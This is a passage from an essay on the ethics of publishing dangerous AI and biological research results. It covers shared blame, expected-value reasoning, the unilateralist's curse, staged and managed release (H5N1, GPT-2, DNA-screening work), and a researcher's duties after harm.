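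Matuschak's restraint is admirable, but an attack would not draw on anything specific in a reading tool, so he would be a sustainer with an unusually large audience. A populariser can also do more than sustain the field. Suppose the researcher's paper was so technical that only experts could use the method, and somebody made a video that let a beginner use it in an afternoon. If the attackers had been beginners, the video might have given them the knowledge they lacked. Its maker would then bear more responsibility than the researcher, despite having discovered nothing.

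The size of a grant is a poor guide to how much blame the funder deserves. A foundation that gives $500 million to AI research in general supports good and bad uses alike. One that gives $300,000 for a single method of making biological models cheaper has chosen what the researcher would produce, and could have asked the questions about it that she should have asked. The smaller funder is therefore closer to her position. But the larger foundation has more power, so it has a stronger duty to reduce future risks. It could require a short assessment of how the results might be used for every project in a sensitive field.

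Chip suppliers are the most powerful sustainers. They are few, hard to replace and very profitable, and nobody could train a large model without them. But their chips are as general-purpose as a software library, and a manufacturer usually can't see what a customer trains. A cloud company that rents out the same chips may see more and can cut a customer off. Both have strong duties to help prevent misuse. Neither is to blame for an attack merely because the attack used its hardware, but a supplier that guessed what a customer was planning and still filled the order would be like someone who sells a gun to a murderer.

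### Could the field manage without its sustainers?

One could object that this line excuses the people who matter most. Without the researcher's paper, the company would still have built its model, but later or for more money. If all the customers had cancelled, there would have been no company, and without reviewers, lecturers and funders there would hardly be a field. The attack therefore required the sustainers as a group, but may not have required any single paper.

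To make the objection more precise, suppose the company has 2,000 customers who each pay $50,000 a year, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that training the model would have cost $200 million without the researcher's method and cost $20 million with it. Her paper then saved the company $180 million, as much as 3,600 customers would pay in a year. One customer contributed very little by comparison, but in two years all the customers together contributed $200 million, more than she did.

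The objection is right that those who sustain the field matter causally, so the distinction between them and researchers cannot depend on the size of a contribution. A government that paid the company $180 million for help with vaccines would have given it as much as the researcher did, but nothing suited to an attack.

But being jointly indispensable is not enough for blame. Farmers are jointly indispensable to AI research too, because they grow the food that engineers eat. Together, the customers made possible everything the company does, including its work on medicines. Parfit's torturers know that together they are causing pain, but none of the customers knew of any particular danger they were supporting. The researcher could also have taken precautions with little sacrifice, whereas a customer who wanted no part in any misuse would have had to give up the product.

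The objection does succeed as an argument about prevention. If 100 of the 2,000 customers said they would leave unless the company screened its users, $5 million a year would be at stake. If screening cost $2 million, the company would save money by agreeing. The enzyme firm could not achieve this alone, because its fee is only $50,000, but it could sign a joint letter or ask about screening when it renews its contract. This is a small duty, and a firm that refused after others had asked would deserve some criticism for indifference, though it would not be guilty of murder.

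### Where experts and lawmakers draw the line

In the survey that the University of Queensland presented in June 2026, 272 AI experts also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned them in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers.

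Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) and developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Users and members of the public had at most moderate ratings, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. Providers of computing power, cloud services and data were rated comparatively low. The study had no separate category for researchers who publish results but build nothing.

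These ratings support the distinction between developers and paying users, but they do not measure blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a regulator could score 5 for a danger it did nothing to create. The low rating for computing providers is surprising under this definition, since a few companies supply most of the computing power that large models need. The experts may have thought that providers know too little about what their customers do.

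Some experts argued that the people furthest "upstream" should do the most. One compared AI developers to social media companies, which should "bear the brunt" of concern about false information even though individuals share it. The comparison works because a social media company controls the platform that every post passes through. A developer has similar control over the use of its model, at least while it keeps the model on its own computers, but a researcher controls access to her results only until she publishes them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that she is more responsible than the developer just because she is further upstream.

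Lawmakers have also concentrated on developers. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and, according to Buddeberg, is meant to balance fundamental rights against innovation. As adopted in 2024, it exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has a similar effect because of how it defines developers. It imposes duties on those who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the heaviest duties on those who also have annual revenues above $500 million. Someone who only publishes a training method is not a developer under this law, even if others use the method to build such a model.

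Lawmakers have good reasons not to regulate publication. Regulators can identify a company that sells a model much more easily than they can judge which of thousands of papers is dangerous, and Buddeberg notes that German and European law protect scientific freedom as a fundamental right. These reasons count against legal duties for researchers, but not against Miller's moral duty to cooperate.

The legal line also excludes some developers. SB 53 identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but biological design models have generally needed far less than the law's threshold, and the researcher's method would reduce the amount further. The company in the running case could therefore have released its model without having to produce a safety plan under SB 53. A researcher who assumes that the law will make developers careful should first check whether it applies to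 those who will use her work.

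## When should a dangerous result be withheld, and who should decide?

If a researcher can't count on developers or the law to prevent misuse, her own decision about what to release matters more. Besides publishing everything or keeping silent, she can usually delay publication, leave out details, show the result only to certain people, or warn those who could build a defence. To choose, she has to weigh the good each option would do against the harm, and she may not be the right person to judge that.

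### Adding up lives

Thomas Douglas proposes a method for making it, which he illustrates with the flu project mentioned earlier: a 50% chance of a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. His scientist has not started work yet, but the arithmetic would be the same for a finished result. If the vaccine and the attack are independent of each other, there are four possible outcomes:

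| Outcome | Probability | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% | 5,000 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% | −100,000 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% | −95,000 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% | 0 |

(Douglas's chapter misprints the last product as 0.5 × 0.05, but its answer of 47.5% is right.) The expected value of the project is the average of the last column, weighted by probability: 2,375 − 2,500 − 2,375 + 0 = −2,500. Abandoning the project causes no deaths, so by this method the scientist should abandon it, even though there is a 95% chance that no attack would follow.

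With the same numbers, the project is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is below 2.5%. The vaccine saves 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives on average, and a 2.5% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people would take the same number. So the scientist only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2.5%, not its exact value. But the break-even point falls as the possible attack gets worse. For an attack that could kill 10 million people, it would be 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the real risk was higher or lower.

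Douglas discusses six objections to the method without saying whether they succeed, because he wants to see how much of it would survive if they did. One is that no single scale measures everything that matters. A count of lives, for example, leaves out the privacy people would lose to new security measures after an attack. Another is that careful calculation takes time and money, so scientists may do better to follow simple rules and calculate only in hard cases. A third is that the method ignores whether the scientist intends an outcome or someone else chooses it, which may matter. The remaining objections, about uncertainty, bias and risk, are more troubling when the harm could be catastrophic.

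When a scientist has no good evidence for any of the probabilities, Douglas would have her use the best estimates she can get but treat the answer as an imperfect guide. She might then prefer a predictable option to one that looks equally good but rests on guesswork. But uncertainty does not justify assuming the best. Suppose she thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the risk of an attack is only 0.5%, and a one-in-four chance that it is 10%. Her average estimate is 0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 2.9%, which is above the break-even point, so she should abandon the project even though she thinks it is probably safe enough.

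People also estimate badly in predictable ways. They exaggerate dangers that come easily to mind, favour outcomes that benefit themselves, and hardly react when the number of victims grows tenfold. Douglas replies that people who rely on intuition have the same biases, and that writing the numbers down makes the biases easier to notice. If scientists are known to underestimate the chance of very bad outcomes, they could correct for this by giving those outcomes extra weight. Counting each death in an attack twice, for instance, would halve the break-even point to 1.25%.

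To explain the objection about risk, Douglas imagines a result with a 50% chance of a good use worth 100 and a 50% chance of a bad use worth −100. Publishing has an expected value of zero, the same as keeping silent. But publishing also carries a 25% chance that only the bad use happens, for a total of −100, and a cautious person would rather avoid that. Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is rational. Whether or not it is, a scientist with a dangerous result has a simpler reason to be cautious. If she waits, she can still publish next year, when there may be a vaccine or better evidence, but she can't take back a published paper.

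Douglas would start from expected value and ask people to justify departing from it. He also points out that scientists who think they have two options often have more. Suppose the flu scientist shared the details only with vaccine laboratories. The chance of a vaccine might fall from 50% to 40%, because some people with good ideas would never see the details, and the chance of an attack might fall from 5% to 0.5%. On average, the project would then save 2,000 lives and cause 500 deaths, a net gain of 1,500 lives. The new numbers are invented, but they show why it helps if a small group the scientist can identify can do most of the good.

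### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines whether publishing an AI result increases or reduces misuse. They consider only effects on security, so a result that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for other reasons.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from one another, if they would never read the paper, or if they lack the skills or equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea mostly helps experts, finished code helps people with little skill, and a trained model helps people who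 could not afford to train one.

Defenders may already know about the danger too. If they don't, the value of telling them depends on how many people would then work on a defence, whether a good defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear bomb.

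AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, where defence is unusually easy. Shevlane and Dafoe expected people who misuse AI to exploit human habits more often than computer code. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and a system that detected fake ones might have to listen to everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

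Their questions have held up better since 2020 than their examples. They used new viruses to illustrate dangers that are hard to defend against, yet in 2023 researchers found a biological security gap that DNA suppliers could mostly close by updating their software. A defence already existed for the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, but even those two companies had expected to take several years to install it. So besides knowing which field a result belongs to, a researcher needs to ask who would have to change what, and how long that would take.

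AI models have probably also changed which attackers benefit from publication. A beginner can ask a model to explain a paper and write the missing code, so publication can now help attackers who would have lacked the skill to use the paper in 2020, unless the model's safeguards stop them. The most skilled attackers may gain less from a paper than they used to, because they could use a model to find the result themselves.

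Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Douglas about what a scientist should do when somebody else might produce the same result. Douglas thinks the scientist should weigh the gamble she takes by going ahead against the gamble the world faces if she doesn't. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore what rivals are about to publish and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Douglas's comparison is more accurate for a scientist who can't influence anyone else. But when every group makes this comparison, each may publish because it expects the others to, as the French physicists did with fission in 1939.

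The training method in the running case was of little direct use to attackers or defenders. But developers and DNA suppliers would have benefited from a warning that biological models were about to become much cheaper. The researcher could have told them privately, given them a few months to prepare, and then published.

### Ten groups with the same result

Suppose ten groups have independently made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group considers the matter carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. So there is a 65% chance that at least one group publishes, and a single publication is enough to make the discovery public. With five groups the chance would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

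If any one of several groups can release a dangerous result, the most optimistic group decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if everyone involved is careful and wants only the common good. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value at an auction tends to win it and pay too much.

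"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several historical examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner to do it. Thomas Austin imported a few in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite.

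The groups could avoid the curse by discussing the discovery with one another. But they may not know who the others are, sharing the details may itself be dangerous, and they may still disagree. A group that can't consult the others can still consider that being the only one of ten to publish would be evidence that it had made a mistake. To bring the overall risk down to 10%, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error from 10% to about 1%.

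They could also vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more of the ten wrongly favour publication is only about 1 in 6,800. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk from 65% to 10%, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it. In practice the errors are correlated, because the groups read the same papers and want the same prizes. If all ten always made the same mistake, there would be no curse and a vote would not reduce the risk.

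The unilateralist's curse is a reason to give the decision to a single body that covers everyone who could release the result. If ten groups had the result and each set up its own ethics committee, the committees might improve each judgement, but any one of them could still wrongly approve release. National committees would have the same problem if the groups were in ten countries, since approval from the most permissive committee would be enough to make the result public worldwide.

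It is less clear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the groups able to publish are the easiest to identify, but these groups don't include scientists who gave up similar work because they thought it too dangerous, or the millions of people who might die in an attack. It may also be unfair to give a vote to a group that intends to publish whatever the others decide.

A rule that lets any one group block publication is no better. If publishing would do good and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is again a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

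A more general objection is that many people who acted alone were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also suggest that the curse may be a greater danger in science than it once was, because scientists win honours for being original and first. Ellsberg is in any case a poor model for someone with a dangerous biological result, because citizens needed his information to judge their government and have no such need for a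 working method of causing an epidemic.

### Four attempts at a middle course

A researcher has five main options between full publication and silence. She can delay publication until a defence is ready. She can redact the details that an attacker would need. She can use staged release, putting out weaker versions first and watching what people do with them. She can control access, giving the details only to vetted people. Or she can disclose the result privately to those who could build a defence. People have tried all of these, with mixed results.

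In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. They had made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. That December the US national board that advises on risky biology recommended publishing the papers without the details and giving the full versions only to scientists with a good reason to see them.

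But nobody had a system for deciding who those scientists were. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting one up quickly was impossible, and it favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board looked at revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. Flu researchers had announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they extended to a year.

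The redaction plan came too late. Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams without anyone planning what to do if they succeeded. Giving vaccine developers private access might still have been a good idea, but it failed because no institution existed to run it.

OpenAI tried staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. It announced the model but withheld the larger versions, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, critics replied with arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat. At first researchers had to request its largest version by email, but the team made it public several months later. Two master's students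 at Brown University reproduced a version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may still have been right, since staged release is meant to test whether the next stage is safe, and waiting did little harm. But OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 from others for long if two students could reproduce it. Gokaslan's comparison also has a weakness, because a company can fix its software in a month, whereas nobody was preparing a way to keep readers from being misled by generated text.

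The third case began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues were preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. DNA suppliers use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team used AI tools to redesign hazardous proteins on a computer and found that the software missed many of the new versions. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council looked at their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

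Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, describes how a research team delayed publishing its finding that AI-designed DNA could slip past biosecurity measures. The team followed a practice from computer security, where people keep a new flaw secret until a fix is in place. They worked in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the new software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 protein variants and that the improved software still missed a small fraction. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

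*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The team then devised the kind of access system the H5N1 papers had lacked. They sorted the data and code by level of danger and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit. Scientists who want the sensitive parts must say who they are and why they need them. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. An endowment pays for the system, which includes rules for lifting the restrictions once the danger has passed. Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement before.

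This is the most successful of the four cases, but it was unusually easy because relatively few companies had to change their software, and they wanted to. It is too early to say how often the committee will turn away people with good reasons or be fooled by someone with bad ones.

The cryptographic weaknesses are harder to deal with because so many organisations have to act. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They then announced that the weaknesses existed, without revealing their methods or exactly when they found them. They said the public faced no immediate threat, urged everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the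 weaknesses, and promised to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

Private disclosure alone would not have worked, because a bank that doesn't know of a danger has little reason to replace its systems quickly. The companies had to say enough in public to make people hurry without helping an attacker. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published its research on a different kind of cryptography in full. The attack it described would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so other scientists could study it with little risk.

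For AI methods like the one in the running case, researchers may also be able to publish the method but restrict the data that would make it dangerous. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five levels of control for biological data, because what a model can do depends heavily on its training data. They report that more than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes similar restrictions on the tools themselves. Either kind of restriction would let the researcher publish a method that helps hospitals everywhere while making it harder for a stranger to misuse it.

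### What openness protects

Publishing a result openly lets anyone use it to build a defence. A researcher who restricts it has to guess who could do so, and she will leave out people she has never heard of. In January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the genome of the new coronavirus on a public website, although the Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission. Within days, the American company Moderna had used it to design its vaccine. Zhang's decision to release the genome, which he made alone, saved many lives.

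Open publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, including mistakes about how dangerous a result is. During the H5N1 dispute, many people believed that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Fouchier clarified in early 2012 that it mostly did not. People who have only a summary of a secret result can't check whether the danger is exaggerated or understated. In December 2026, outside cryptographers had to take it largely on trust that the withheld weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

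The mathematician and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people should trust a code because it has survived serious attempts to break it, not because nobody has published an attack. Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that there is time to fix those systems, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. Mathematical ideas will not stay inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories, so if honest researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may find them first.

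Goldwasser's argument is strongest where defenders can act on what they learn, for example by replacing a weak code. It is weaker for a biological threat with no vaccine in prospect, because defenders may be unable to act even if they learn of the threat sooner. Even in cryptography, it is a better argument for continuing the research and warning people than for publishing every detail at once.

Withholding results can also be unfair. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for a time, because companies in rich countries used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Restricting research can create a similar division. A committee will trust an applicant from a famous university more readily than one from a small hospital in a poor country, even if the hospital has more patients to treat. In one of Douglas's examples, set in 2030, a scientist finds a cheap way to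 make useful viruses on outdated machines. Publishing it could bring new treatments to developing countries, but military and terrorist groups everywhere have the same machines. If the scientist doesn't publish, patients in poor countries lose the most, and they have had no say in the decision.

Finally, secret knowledge gives power to whoever holds it. Someone who knows a weakness in a widely used code may be able to read other people's messages until those people replace the code. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for both protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, so it can have reasons to keep a weakness secret. In December 2026 it urged a faster switch to safer standards, which suggests that this time it put defence first. A company that withholds a method as too dangerous to publish can also benefit, because its own engineers can still use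 the method while its competitors can't.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether people are using such power well. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government asked the laboratories to pause this line of cryptography research, and that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's response to the encryption problem. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed claims that it asked for a pause. Citizens don't know whether anyone made such a request, so they can't judge whether it was wise.

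All this is a strong case for disclosing that a danger exists, who is dealing with it, and when they will release the rest, but a much weaker one for publishing the few details that only an attacker needs.

### Who should decide?

The researcher has to make the first judgement, since nobody else may know that the result exists, but she usually shouldn't make the final decision. Lev and Keren proposed dividing the task because of researchers' limited knowledge and bias. She also can't tell whether she is the most optimistic of ten people with the same result. A company is no better placed to make the final decision. OpenAI decided alone about GPT-2, and nobody outside the company had to agree with its reasons for withholding the model or for releasing it.

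Security agencies know more about threats, but they tend to see the dangers of publication more clearly than the benefits. By 1980 American officials had a sensible way to use an agency's knowledge without letting it make the final decision. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes how the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sent proposals on cryptography to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review. The foundation would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons, and even then the foundation could still fund the work.

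Something similar could work for dangerous AI results. A standing panel could include scientists from the field, people who would have to build the defence, security officials, and some members of the public, who would bear most of the harm. Its members should come from several countries; otherwise the most permissive country will decide for all of them. The panel should give reasons, at least in outline, and set a date to review each decision. No single member should have a veto. Douglas leaves open whether experts or a representative body should decide. Experts are better at estimating how likely an attack is, but they have no special authority to say how much risk other people should bear, so the panel should include both experts and members of the public.

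No such panel exists for AI, and building one that most laboratories trusted would take years. Until then, the best available model is the Microsoft team's approach of consulting people with different interests before publishing, letting an outside body control access, and deciding in advance how the secrecy will end. Most researchers can't pay for an endowment, but any of them can consult two or three people who have nothing to gain from the paper before publishing it.

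### When is it wrong to keep silent?

Silence about a dangerous result can also cause harm, though people who worry about misuse sometimes treat it as the safe choice. Suppose a researcher finds a gap in the software that screens DNA orders and tells nobody, for fear of helping attackers. Two years later a group finds the same gap without her help, orders what it needs and kills many people. The suppliers would have closed the gap within months if she had told them, so by the but-for test her silence was a cause of the deaths. She is to blame for it because a private warning would have been easy and added almost no risk. Her fear was a good reason not to publish the gap, but not to keep it from the suppliers.

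Withholding a useful result is usually less serious than publishing a dangerous one. If the risk of an attack in Douglas's example were 1% instead of 5%, going ahead would save 1,500 more people than it killed on average, and a scientist who held the result back would be allowing those people to die. If allowing harm is less bad than enabling it, she may lean towards silence when the numbers are close, but here they are not. She would deserve little blame if she had made an honest, careful estimate that turned out to be wrong. If she had never asked anyone, she would be negligent in the same way as someone who publishes without thinking, and it would be worse if she could have shared the result safely with vaccine laboratories.

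The reasons for withholding a result matter too. A company that calls a method too dangerous to publish, but uses it to build a product it sells, can't claim to be protecting the public unless it takes at least as much care with the product. If it withheld the method mainly to stay ahead of competitors, it would be responsible for the people the method could have helped, and for misleading everyone about why it withheld the method.

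A researcher who has warned the right people may still have to do more if they ignore her. People who find software flaws often set a deadline after which they publish, whether or not the company has fixed the problem. This puts pressure on the company and lets users protect themselves. A fixed deadline would be reckless for a biological weakness that nobody knows how to repair, but the researcher could still go to another agency, or say publicly that there is a problem without explaining how to exploit it. If she does nothing more for years, while people who could have protected themselves remain unaware, her original warning no longer justifies her silence.

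## What does a researcher owe once harm has happened or looks likely?

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Clara, each publish a training method for biological models in the same month. The methods are equally risky, and each researcher spends half an hour thinking about the risk when it deserved a week. Attackers then use a model built with Ruth's method to kill thousands of people, while nobody misuses Clara's. Most people would be far angrier with Ruth, even though she and Clara acted the same way.

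### Moral luck

The philosopher Thomas Nagel illustrated this problem in "Moral Luck" (1979) with a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only slight negligence to regret, though he drove in exactly the same way. The common belief that we shouldn't judge people for things they couldn't control therefore conflicts with another common belief, that the driver who kills a child has done something worse than the one who gets home safely.

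Nagel thought that if we judged people only on what they controlled, we would have almost nothing left to judge, because the situations they face and their character also depend on luck.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would say that Ruth is to blame for more things than Clara, including the deaths, but is not more blameworthy. This seems right. People are angrier with Ruth partly because carelessness usually comes to light only after it has hurt somebody, so nobody investigates Clara. It would be fairer to be harder on Clara as well as gentler on Ruth.

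Still, it would be disturbing if Ruth read about the attack and carried on as calmly as Clara. Bernard Williams, writing on moral luck at the same time as Nagel, imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. His friends would rightly tell him he was not to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed too readily. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. People feel it only about things they did themselves, and it often makes them want to make amends. A researcher who had taken every reasonable precaution could feel it too.

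Ruth may therefore have duties of repair that Clara lacks, even though they are equally blameworthy. If two children throw balls carelessly and only one ball breaks a window, both children deserve the same telling-off, but only the one who broke the window should pay for it. Ruth's method has victims, and their families can ask her what she knew. She also understands the method better than anyone else, and investigators may need that knowledge.

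Compensation is harder to justify, because it seems unfair that paying it could ruin Ruth while Clara, who took a similar risk, pays nothing. Car insurance handles this problem by spreading the cost among drivers. Research groups working on biological models could pay into a fund in the same way, though Ruth would still have to answer the families herself.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

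David Enoch, in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), explains how someone can owe something without having done wrong. He rejects moral luck, so he does not think a bad outcome can make anyone more blameworthy. But he distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility, which is an act, like making a promise, and is sometimes morally required. A parent whose toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, for example, ought to apologise and offer to replace it. Similarly, Williams's driver is not to blame for the child's death, but he would be to blame for treating it as no concern of his.

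On this view, a researcher should take responsibility after an attack even if she had taken proper care. She could explain to the victims' families why she published, tell them what she would do differently, and offer to help the people trying to prevent another attack.

The duty to apologise needs a limit, or the people who developed backpropagation would have to apologise for every crime anyone commits with AI. It is probably stronger the more specific the researcher's contribution was. She also has to be careful how she apologises, because families may hear an apology as a confession, and agonising publicly over her guilt can distract people from the company that released the model.

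### What can she still do?

A researcher has several ways to respond, and most of them work better before an attack than after one.

| Response | What it can achieve | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Developers, suppliers and officials can act before an attack | When nobody has time to act on it |
| Helping to build defences | Protection against this attack and later ones | When the attack comes first, though it may stop the next one |
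| Correcting the result or restricting access | Fewer new people get the dangerous version | When many copies are already in circulation |
| Giving evidence | Investigators and lawmakers learn what went wrong | When they have already made their decisions |
| Refusing further work | The next improvement may take longer | When others can continue without her |
| Leaving | She stops contributing and may be freer to speak | When the system is finished |

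The first two usually matter most because they can save lives directly. In the earlier invented example, a researcher who published a dangerous result 18 months before a rival added 6,000 expected deaths, or 4,000 a year. If she then helped finish the defence six months sooner, she would prevent 2,000 deaths, a third of the number she had added.

Correcting a result has narrower effects. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers used to train image generators. LAION, the German nonprofit that made the collection, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with more than 2,000 links removed. The correction protected people who downloaded the collection afterwards, but LAION could not recall old copies or models that developers had already trained on them.

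Refusing to take part or resigning mostly affects what the researcher herself contributes, and she may lose access to the information and colleagues she would need to warn anyone. If she has evidence that a company is about to release a dangerous model, then before resigning she should usually try to warn someone who can stop the release.

### Oppenheimer, Rotblat and Hinton

From the Manhattan Project, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The physicists' influence depended heavily on when they used it. (They were also closer to developers than to researchers, since they built the weapon for the government that dropped it.)

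Oppenheimer had the most influence before Hiroshima. In June 1945 he and three other scientists advised the US government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. The next month Szilard circulated a petition against using it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. According to the physicist Edward Teller, Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it at Los Alamos, the laboratory where they both worked.

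Oppenheimer never said that he regretted helping to build the atomic bomb, but in October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. This only irritated Truman. Oppenheimer was more useful as the main scientific author of a 1946 plan to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The United States presented a stricter version at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. He continued to advise the government until he lost his security clearance in 1954. Advising gave him a chance to limit the danger, but only while officials wanted to hear from him.

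Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one. Security officers falsely accused him of meeting Soviet agents, and he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so he didn't warn anyone by leaving. He didn't expect his departure to make any difference, and the others tested a bomb seven months later.

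Rotblat's later work mattered far more than his leaving Los Alamos, which kept him from having a part in Hiroshima but did not make anyone safer. He moved into medical physics and helped show how much radioactive fallout the new hydrogen bombs produced. In 1957 he helped start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control in private. Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev credited Pugwash with helping reduce the nuclear danger, and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

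Geoffrey Hinton is closer to the researcher in the running case, because he is best known for general methods. He helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s. In May 2023 he left Google and told *The New York Times* that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from misusing AI. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. This is very probably true of backpropagation, since several people discovered versions of it independently. But the excuse applies only to what he did in the 1980s and has no bearing on what he should do now.

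Hinton seems to agree. He said he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he has warned about them ever since. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he felt no guilty regret, only the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances but fears it may turn out badly. That is very close to what Williams meant by agent-regret.

### The warnings of 2026

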